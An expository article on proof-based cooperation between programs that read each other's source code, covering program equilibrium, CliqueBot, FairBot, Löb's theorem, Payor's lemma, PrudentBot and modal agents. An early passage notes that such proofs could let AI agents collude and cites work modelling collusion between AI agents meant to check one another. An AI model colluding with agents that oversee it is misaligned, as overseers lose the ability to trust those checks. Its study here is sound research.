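# Proof-based cooperation between programs and what it certifies about an agent

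## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Proof-based cooperation is a way for two programs to cooperate in a game they play only once. Each program receives the other's source code before it moves, searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. This is part of open-source game theory, the study of games between agents that can see each other's inner workings. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They have human institutions in mind as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as a program can read another program's code.

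The best-known result in the area, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), is that two programs can reach mutual cooperation through proof without being copies of each other, and without either risking cooperation with a program that defects. This matters to AI safety researchers because AI agents that trade with each other could use such proofs to make deals they can rely on, but could also use them to collude. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another.

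### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Howard (1988), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one point more by defecting whatever Column does, so defection *dominates* cooperation. The same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

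Repeating the game can change this, because a player can punish a defection in a later round. But Howard notes that every equilibrium still consists of constant defection if the players know the number of rounds in advance. The one-shot game has no later rounds, so any reason to cooperate must come from something other than future punishment.

### Why "I will if you will" seems circular

One obvious remedy is a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I will do X if you will do Y". If each player could bind itself to cooperate provided the other does, the dilemma would seem to go away.

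Such rules often fail to determine what happens. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two players who both commit to match the other's move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit these commitments, so the rules don't determine which occurs. If one player commits to match and the other commits to do the opposite, no outcome fits. They give the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

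Credibility is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) questions why players who can fully see each other's intentions should expect each other to follow through when there is something to gain by not doing so. A player who now intends to cooperate can still change their mind.

Kalai and colleagues remove the circularity by letting a rule depend on the rule the other player has chosen, but not on the move that rule produces. They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. A tough lawyer is aggressive against everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive against anyone else. Each lawyer's type is fixed before the negotiation starts, so every pairing has exactly one outcome. If both spouses have flexible lawyers, a spouse who switches to a tough one only makes the other side's lawyer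 aggressive too.

A program can do the lawyer's job. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is two things at once, a set of instructions for the machine to carry out and a file that other programs can read. So a program can contain an instruction about the text of the other player's program. This gives a sentence like "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" an exact meaning. It also deals with credibility, since the person who wrote the program has no further say after submitting it. The machine runs the text that the other side has read, and there is no later moment at which the writer could decide to ignore it. (All of this assumes that the text on display really is the text that runs.)

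### Program equilibrium

Submitting programs creates a new game in which the players are the two designers and each chooses a program. The programs read each other and output moves in the original game, and the designers receive the resulting payoffs. The first designer's payoff is U₁(p, q) when the first designer submits p and the second submits q. The pair (p, q) is a *program equilibrium* if U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ the first designer could submit instead, and the same condition holds for the second designer.

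This only makes sense if all admissible programs stop and output a move against every other. Tennenholtz guarantees that they do by using a small programming language without loops.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that treating the designers as the ones in equilibrium sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason. Critch and colleagues worry instead about whether designers can foresee how their programs will play, as equilibrium requires. Even the outcome of a single match can be hard to work out when the programs reason about each other, so Critch and colleagues want to study the matches in their own right.

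### CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot

The two simplest programs are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. A third program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Their matches give the following payoffs, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
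| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. If both programs are CooperateBots, either designer could get 3 by switching to DefectBot, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits any other program, the comparison fails, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviating designer gets at most 1. This holds whatever the other program does, because CliqueBot checks only whether the texts match. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is now a stable outcome of a game played once. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It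 cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates.

Howard describes how a program can recognise a copy of itself without containing endlessly nested quotations of its own text. The program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the first part of the opponent's text equals the quoted passage, and that the rest is that same passage in quotation marks. Programmers call this trick quining. Howard wrote such a program in BASIC and imagined a tournament in which five copies of it and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognising program gets 2 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

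CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares the text of programs. If one designer adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, the two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts no longer match, so both defect and both designers get 1. Howard saw that a few extra spaces are enough to cause this. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds the case of a program in another programming language. R. P. McAfee had found the same solution independently in 1984, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that he expressed it as a formula of recursion theory. The two original CliqueBots would therefore have defected against each other.

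A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but then the designers of any two cooperating programs have to anticipate each other's programs. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest of the code could differ. This is an improvement, but two designers would still need to write that subroutine identically.

An opponent that passes the copy test has exactly the same code as the program, so it would do the same thing given the same input, in this game or any other. But a failed test gives the program no information about what the opponent will do, and most opponents worth cooperating with will fail.

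### Two programs that simulate each other never stop

A more natural approach is to look at what the opponent does. Let A be a program that runs the opponent's code with A's own code as the input, then copies the resulting move. A works well against simple opponents, cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against DefectBot.

Suppose B is a program of the same kind. To choose its move, A simulates B playing against A. The simulated B must first simulate A playing against B, which is the computation that A began with. The simulations therefore nest without end, and A never chooses a move.

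A time limit makes the programs stop, but it does not make them cooperate. Suppose each program simulates the other for at most N steps and defects if it has no answer by then. The opponent needs its own N steps of simulation before it moves, plus a few more to output the move, so neither simulation finishes in time and both programs defect. Howard observed that a program with a larger limit can predict one with a smaller limit, which gives a hierarchy of predictors with no top, but this is no help to two equals. (Programs that sometimes skip the simulation at random do escape the loop, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study them.)

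Proofs offer another way out because we can often know what a program does without running it. Anyone who reads DefectBot's code can see that it defects against every opponent, including opponents whose code would run forever.

### Proofs about programs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can search for one by brute force. The programs that Critch and colleagues describe go through all strings of characters in alphabetical order, up to some maximum length, and check whether each one is a proof of the target statement.

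Most authors use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. A theory of numbers can be used to reason about programs because a program is a text, and a fixed code can turn any text into a number. "Program X cooperates with program Y" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, usually written X(Y) = C, while X(Y) = D means that X defects. Proofs are texts too, so for every sentence p there is another arithmetical sentence, written □p and read "box p", which means that some number encodes a PA proof of p. Levine stresses the difference between "PA proves p", which is a claim we make about PA from outside, and □p, which is a sentence that can be used inside a PA proof.

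A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. The sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of ⊥"), where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, expresses the consistency of PA. Soundness is the stronger property, since a theory can be free of contradictions and still prove something false. Soundness also gives a successful search its value, because if PA is sound and a program finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates, then the opponent does cooperate.

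Failed searches are harder to reason about. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against any program X, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C], the statement that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with X. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so showing that even one sentence has no proof would show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that there is no such proof. If PA had a proof that DefectBot cooperates with X, this proof and the proof that DefectBot defects would together yield a contradiction in PA, which the new axiom rules out. This matters for any program that searches PA for a proof of cooperation, with no limit on length, and defects if there is none. Such a program defects against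 DefectBot, but proving that it does requires PA+1.

### From conduct to values

If a program proves that its opponent will cooperate, the proof establishes only the opponent's move in that one game, not its values, meaning what it aims at across situations. An example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows how much an agent's conduct and values can differ.

Two charitable funds, each run by an AI system whose code is public, each have $10,000 to spend. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each also values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar, and places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If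 each fund could prove that the other will give to the climate provided it does the same, both would give, and both proofs would be correct. But each fund would still rather spend its own money on its own streets, so it would be wrong to read the proof as evidence that the other fund cares most about the climate.

People who worry about the safety of AI agents usually want to know the agents' goals as well as their individual actions. Levine notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and he leaves open how much of an agent's goals anyone can infer from its behaviour. A proof is much better evidence than a few observations, because it establishes what a program will do before the program does it. What, if anything, does a proof of cooperation show about the cooperating agent's values, and could a proof that covered more than one game show more?

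## FairBot and the proof that two FairBots cooperate

FairBot is the simplest program that bases its move on a proof about its opponent. It cooperates with an opponent X exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        output C
    otherwise:
        output D
```

FairBot's code has to refer to itself, because the question is what X does against FairBot. The quining trick that CliqueBot uses takes care of this. With FB for FairBot and ↔ for "if and only if", the whole program fits on one line:

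FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

FairBot's rule is a conditional commitment in which "I will cooperate if you will" becomes "I will cooperate if I can prove that you will".

The unlimited proof search is an idealisation. A real machine that found no proof would keep searching and never reach the last line. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic. FairBot cooperates with X if the sentence FB(X) = C is true, and defects if it is false. Programs with a limit on proof length do stop, but the argument below must be put in a bounded form to apply to them.

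### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

Suppose FairBot cooperates with X. By its definition, there is a PA proof that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable.

The argument uses no information about X's code. If nobody can analyse X, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects. The argument assumes only that PA is sound, or at least that it proves nothing false about what these programs do.

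### Why most people expect two FairBots to defect

It is less clear what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each one cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes the usual reasoning that, with no "leap of faith" in the code telling either program to go first, both searches run until they hit their limit and both programs defect. Imagining the proof itself leads to the same answer. It would seem to have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do.

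Critch writes that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, himself included, all got it wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later put it to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection. These are the speakers' informal counts, not survey results, and they concern FairBots with a length limit, but they suggest that the mistake is a natural one.

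### Löb's theorem

If FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, X is FairBot and the definition becomes

FB(FB) = C ↔ □[FB(FB) = C].

The sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is thus equivalent to the statement that PA proves it. Gödel studied a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, which PA can neither prove nor refute. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and in 1955 Martin Löb answered that they are always provable, as Bailitis, Kirst and Forster recount in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (2025). PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates with its copy.

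The general result is Löb's theorem: if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

Anyone who trusts PA will accept □p → p ("if PA proves p, then p is true") for every sentence p, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove this implication only for sentences that it proves anyway. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself, and so would prove something false if the hypothesis were false.

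For the same reason, the argument that FairBot is unexploitable has to be made outside PA. Suppose PA could prove that if FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, then DefectBot cooperates with FairBot. Writing DB for DefectBot, this is the sentence □[DB(FB) = C] → DB(FB) = C. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that DefectBot cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem needs three standard properties of the box.

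- *Necessitation*: if PA proves p, then PA proves □p. PA can itself check the proof of p.
- *Distribution*: PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). A proof of "if p then q" followed by a proof of p gives a proof of q.
- *Internal necessitation*: PA proves □p → □□p. This is the first property again, but now as a sentence that PA itself proves.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, the counterpart of quining in arithmetic, supplies a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then p". PA proves every line in the table below.

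| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □p → p | the theorem's assumption |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → p) | definition of ψ |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → p)) | line 2, necessitation |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → p) | line 3, distribution |
| 5 | □(□ψ → p) → (□□ψ → □p) | distribution |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □p) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | internal necessitation |
| 8 | □ψ → □p | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ → p | lines 8 and 1 |
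| 10 | ψ | line 9, definition of ψ |
| 11 | □ψ | line 10, necessitation |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 2 to 8 hold for any sentence p and show that a proof of ψ would give a proof of p. Line 9 uses the assumption and is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. Since ψ is provable and its provability implies p, p follows.

In the game, p stands for "both FairBots cooperate". The proof avoids an endless chain of programs proving things about each other because a single sentence, ψ, replaces the chain by referring to itself. Critch and colleagues admit that this may leave the reader unsatisfied, since ψ is hard to connect with anything the two programs do. They leave as an open problem whether there is a more direct argument in which an entire proof refers to itself, beginning with "This proof is a proof of C".

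### The derivation for two separate programs

A FairBot and its exact copy automatically make the same move, which could make that case misleading. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second derivation for two distinct programs, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and let B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". PA proves each of the following.

1. □A → B and □B → A. This comes from reading the two programs. A proof that FB₁ cooperates is what makes FB₂ cooperate, and vice versa.
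2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves both B, the sentence FB₁ needs, and A, the sentence FB₂ needs, so both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked a version with length limits in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

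The proof of "A and B" depends only on the two programs' code, and its validity in PA does not depend on whether anyone has run either program. The proof therefore exists before either search begins, and each program can find it without help from the other. The "leap of faith" reasoning is wrong because it depends on each program waiting for the other to act.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each designer gets 2 and could get more only if their program defected while the other cooperated, but FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

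FairBot's rule is conditional, but FB₁ ends up with an unconditional proof that FB₂ cooperates with it. The condition "if you will" appears only in line 1, as a fact about how the two programs work.

### Why the circle closes on cooperation

The same argument does not prove that both FairBots defect, although mutual defection also seems to fit the two rules. Let p be "both FairBots defect". Löb's theorem would yield p if PA could prove □p → p, but PA can't prove this from the code. FairBot looks only for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if there is none. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. A proof of cooperation triggers cooperation directly. Barasz and colleagues call this the "positive criterion for action", and it breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes.

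CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), a program from Critch and colleagues, defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates otherwise. Because a proof of defection triggers defection, the reasoning that shows two FairBots cooperate also shows that two CUPODs with a large enough length limit defect against each other. This happens even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot, since it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates. Critch and colleagues conclude that before an organisation opens its inner workings to others, it should replace rules like "cooperate unless we are sure they will defect" with rules like "cooperate once we are sure they will cooperate".

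### Different languages and different proof systems

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot still works when two designers use different programming languages, because it tries to prove a sentence about the opponent's move, and PA can express that sentence for a program in any language. The designers can also use different codes for turning texts into numbers.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. Suppose FB₁ searches for proofs in T₁ and FB₂ searches in T₂. Barasz and colleagues require a shared core system S that meets three conditions: Löb's theorem holds for S, everything S proves is also provable in both T₁ and T₂, and S can prove the facts about the two programs that the derivation uses. Write □ₛ for provability in S. A proof of A in S gives a proof of A in T₂, which makes FB₂ cooperate, so □ₛA → B. In the same way, □ₛB → A. The rest of the derivation works with □ₛ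 in place of □. S therefore proves A and B, so T₁ and T₂ prove them too, and both programs cooperate.

The two systems may even contradict each other. One FairBot could use PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two programs still cooperate because both systems share PA as a core.

The second of these FairBots can be exploited, though. Its extra axiom is false if PA is consistent, so its proof system isn't sound. If its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, this FairBot would "prove" that the opponent cooperates and would cooperate with it, and the opponent would defect. Mutual cooperation requires only the core that the two proof systems share, but each program's protection from exploitation depends on the soundness of its own proof system.

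The opponent also does not have to be a FairBot. Line 1 of the derivation uses only the half of FairBot's definition that says a proof of the other side's cooperation is *enough* for cooperation. The derivation works for any opponent with this property, provided PA can prove that the opponent has it.

Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, still considers cooperation through Löb's theorem very fragile, because the difference between PA and PA+1 can determine whether agents cooperate, even though someone who trusts one of these systems will normally trust the other. The shared-core argument shows that two plain FairBots don't have this problem. Demski is mainly discussing a more general kind of agent, which searches for the action with the best provable consequences. But the difference between PA and PA+1 does matter for PrudentBot, a more selective variant of FairBot.

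### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without the sentence ψ. His lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. PA again proves every line of the proof.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | true whatever x is |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the lemma's assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
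| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4, necessitation |
| 6 | x | lines 5 and 3 |

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor internal necessitation. The self-reference is already in the assumption about x.

Critch (2023) states this in words for a group of people in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". He reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will. By the lemma, a group cooperates if it provably cooperates whenever it verifies its own trustworthiness.

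*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post by Critch from the same year, turns this into a theorem about three agents. Let A, B and C now be the statements that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E be "A and B and C". Each agent has its own proof system that extends PA, and □ᴇ means "provable in all three systems". Each agent cooperates if it can prove □ᴇE → E in its own system. When all three have such proofs, all three cooperate, which gives □ᴇ(□ᴇE → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E as x, so E follows. The agents also cooperate if each instead looks for a proof that the other two will cooperate, but Critch notes that the argument then involves many more layers of agents reasoning about each other.

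Critch claims that this approach makes proofs of group cooperation about three times shorter, with around 6 lines of logic instead of around 18. The 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem, which a program could store and reuse, while the 6 seem to cover only the lemma. He also counts lines rather than symbols, so the figures don't measure how much less searching a real program would do.

A reader of Critch's post worried about the rule because □ᴇE → E is true whenever □ᴇE is false. An agent that could prove that nobody will ever prove E would therefore pass the test trivially and cooperate with a group that was bound to fail. Payor replied that Löb's theorem prevents this, since a system like PA cannot prove that a sentence has no proof. His reply works if all the agents use the same system, but not always if they use different ones. In a group with one agent that uses PA+1, one that uses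 PA and one that always defects, PA proves that E is false. PA+1 can then prove that PA has no proof of E, just as it can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The PA+1 agent therefore passes the test and cooperates, and the defector exploits it.

Payor's lemma also gives PA no new theorems. As Demski points out, Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the assumption of Payor's lemma is equivalent to the assumption of Löb's. In a later note on *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor wrote that his constructions might be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought. Demski sees more promise in the lemma for agents that reason with probabilities, where the equivalence no longer holds. Payor looked for an alternative to Löb's theorem because he wants agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and he doesn't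 think the Löbian proof is a good model of that.

### FairBot's weakness

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot gets 2 points, although it could have got 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues count this as a serious fault.

FairBot's fault is that it looks only for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and never checks how the opponent treats other programs. It finds this proof against both another FairBot and CooperateBot, even though only the other FairBot would defect against a program that always defects.

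## PrudentBot and the general theory of modal agents

PrudentBot corrects FairBot's fault by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        output C
    otherwise:
        output D
```

PrudentBot's two conditions are a cooperation test, which FairBot also uses, and a DefectBot test, which concerns a hypothetical match between X and DefectBot. X never receives DefectBot's code when it plays PrudentBot, but X's own code determines what it would do if it did. PrudentBot's certificate adds a sentence about X's action in that hypothetical match to FairBot's single sentence about the current game, which makes it the simplest case of a proof that covers more than one game.

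With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the program becomes

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] and □(¬□⊥ → X(DB) = D).

The last part means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then X defects against DefectBot". This is equivalent to PA+1 proving that X defects against DefectBot, because proving a conclusion with an extra axiom is equivalent to proving "if this axiom holds, then the conclusion holds" without it.

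### Four results about PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, defects against CooperateBot, and cooperates with both FairBot and itself. The proofs assume that PA and PA+1 are sound.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. If it cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with it, so X does cooperate.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so a sound theory cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against it. CooperateBot therefore fails the DefectBot test, and PrudentBot defects against it, getting 3 points where FairBot gets 2.

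Cooperation with FairBot takes a few more steps.

1. PA+1 proves FB(DB) = D. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that there is no such proof.
2. PA can check the proof in line 1, so PA proves □(¬□⊥ → FB(DB) = D). In other words, PA proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test.
3. Only the cooperation test remains, so PA proves PB(FB) = C ↔ □[FB(PB) = C].
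4. By FairBot's definition, PA proves FB(PB) = C ↔ □[PB(FB) = C].
5. Lines 3 and 4 have the same form as the two implications in the derivation for two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both programs cooperate.

Line 2 is essential. The argument from Löb's theorem takes place inside PA, so FairBot must pass the DefectBot test and PA must also prove that it passes.

To analyze a match between two PrudentBots, we need to know that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so it proves that PrudentBot's cooperation test fails and PB(DB) = D. As before, PA then proves PB(PB) = C ↔ □[PB(PB) = C], and by Löb's theorem the two cooperate.

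A PrudentBot forms a program equilibrium with another PrudentBot or with a FairBot, for the same reason that two FairBots do. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, finds this reassuring because two designers can choose different proof-based programs without consulting each other and still cooperate.

### Modal agents and their ranks

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent moves against it and against simpler agents.

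The exact definition goes by ranks. X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a formula φ, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

The formula φ can contain boxes and the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"), but every statement about Z's moves has to be inside a box. An agent of rank 0, such as CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot, consults no third party. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it consults DefectBot. An agent can consult only agents of lower rank, so every chain of definitions ends.

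CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Because φ mentions only moves, a modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they make the same moves against everyone. Suppose we add a comment to CliqueBot's code but still have the modified program compare its opponent with CliqueBot's original text. The modified program makes the same moves as CliqueBot against everyone, but CliqueBot defects against it and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

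### Why each pairing has exactly one outcome

When two modal agents meet, each one's move depends on proofs about the other's. Such circular rules could allow more than one outcome or none, as can commitments to match the other player's move or to do the opposite.

The boxes prevent this. Let p be the statement that X cooperates with Y. Substituting Y's formula into X's gives an equation of the form p ↔ F(p), in which p occurs only inside boxes. *A primer on provability logic* shows that such an equation always has a solution that doesn't mention p, called a *fixed point*, and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. For two FairBots the equation is p ↔ □p, and by Löb's theorem its only solution is "true". Each pairing of modal agents therefore has one outcome, which depends on nothing in their code except their formulas.

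### Working out a match on a line of worlds

We can find this outcome without searching for proofs by using a line of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every statement about a match is either true or false at each world. The ordinary connectives work as usual within a world, and □p is true at a world exactly when p is true at every *lower* world.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so □p is true there for every p. Even □⊥ is true there, as though PA were inconsistent. From world 1 on, □⊥ is false because the contradiction ⊥ is false at world 0. Logicians call this arrangement a Kripke model. A world does not count as lower than itself. If it did, □p → p would be true at every world, but PA cannot prove that implication for every p. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies the same technique to agents based on Payor's lemma.

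PA proves a statement about a match between modal agents if the statement is true at every world. PA+1 proves it if it is true from world 1 on, and PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves it if it is true from world 2 on. A modal agent's move in a match stops changing after some world, a fact that Mennen (2017) uses in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* to study games with different payoffs. The agent actually makes the move it settles on. The low worlds represent ways in which PA or one of its extensions could be inconsistent, and none of these occurs if the theories are sound.

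FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □[DB(FB) = C] is true. At world 0 every box is true, so FairBot cooperates. At world 1 the box is false because DefectBot defected at world 0, and it stays false from then on. FairBot's moves are therefore C, D, D, D and so on.

PrudentBot against CooperateBot takes one more step. The cooperation test succeeds at every world. The statement inside the box of the DefectBot test is "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". This statement is true at world 0, where "PA is consistent" is false, and false at every higher world. The box is therefore true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot plays C, C, D, D and so on.

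The same procedure gives the rest of the table. Each row shows the move of the program in the first column.

| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
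| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |

The table also shows how strong a theory an observer would need to predict each move. PA is enough for all the matches that end in cooperation. PA+1 proves that FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

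There is only one outcome because the moves at each world depend only on moves at lower worlds, so we can fill in the row from left to right and never have a choice. This works even for a matcher and its opposite, if both act on proofs. Suppose A cooperates if it proves that B cooperates, and B cooperates if it proves that A defects. A's moves are C, C, D, D and so on, while B's are C, D, D, D and so on, so both defect.

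Two of the researchers, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that works out the outcomes of matches between modal agents. Deciding what is provable in this logic can take impractically long for large formulas, but the formulas for these agents are short. Patrick LaVictoire, another of the researchers, writes in the post announcing the paper that he and his co-authors found PrudentBot only after they had this program. Their best earlier candidate, Masquerade, had most of the properties they wanted but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot.

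### Why the DefectBot test needs PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests. This weaker version still cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where every box is true, and defects from world 1 on. When it plays a copy of itself, its DefectBot test is □["my opponent defects against DefectBot"]. The statement inside the box is false at world 0, so the test fails from world 1 on. The program's moves against itself are therefore C, D, D, D and so on, which means it defects against itself. It also defects against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 too.

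Oesterheld gives the intuition. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot and PrudentBot would find any proof they searched for and cooperate with everybody, including DefectBot. Proving that either program defects against anyone therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, and PA+1 includes this assumption.

Even PA+1 is too weak to prove that some opponents defect against DefectBot. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent X with the rule X(Z) = C ↔ □□[Z(X) = C], meaning that X cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. X cooperates with itself, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound. Its moves against DefectBot are C, C, D, D and so on, so PA+2 proves that it defects but PA+1 does not. PrudentBot therefore defects against X, and X defects too, so both get 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

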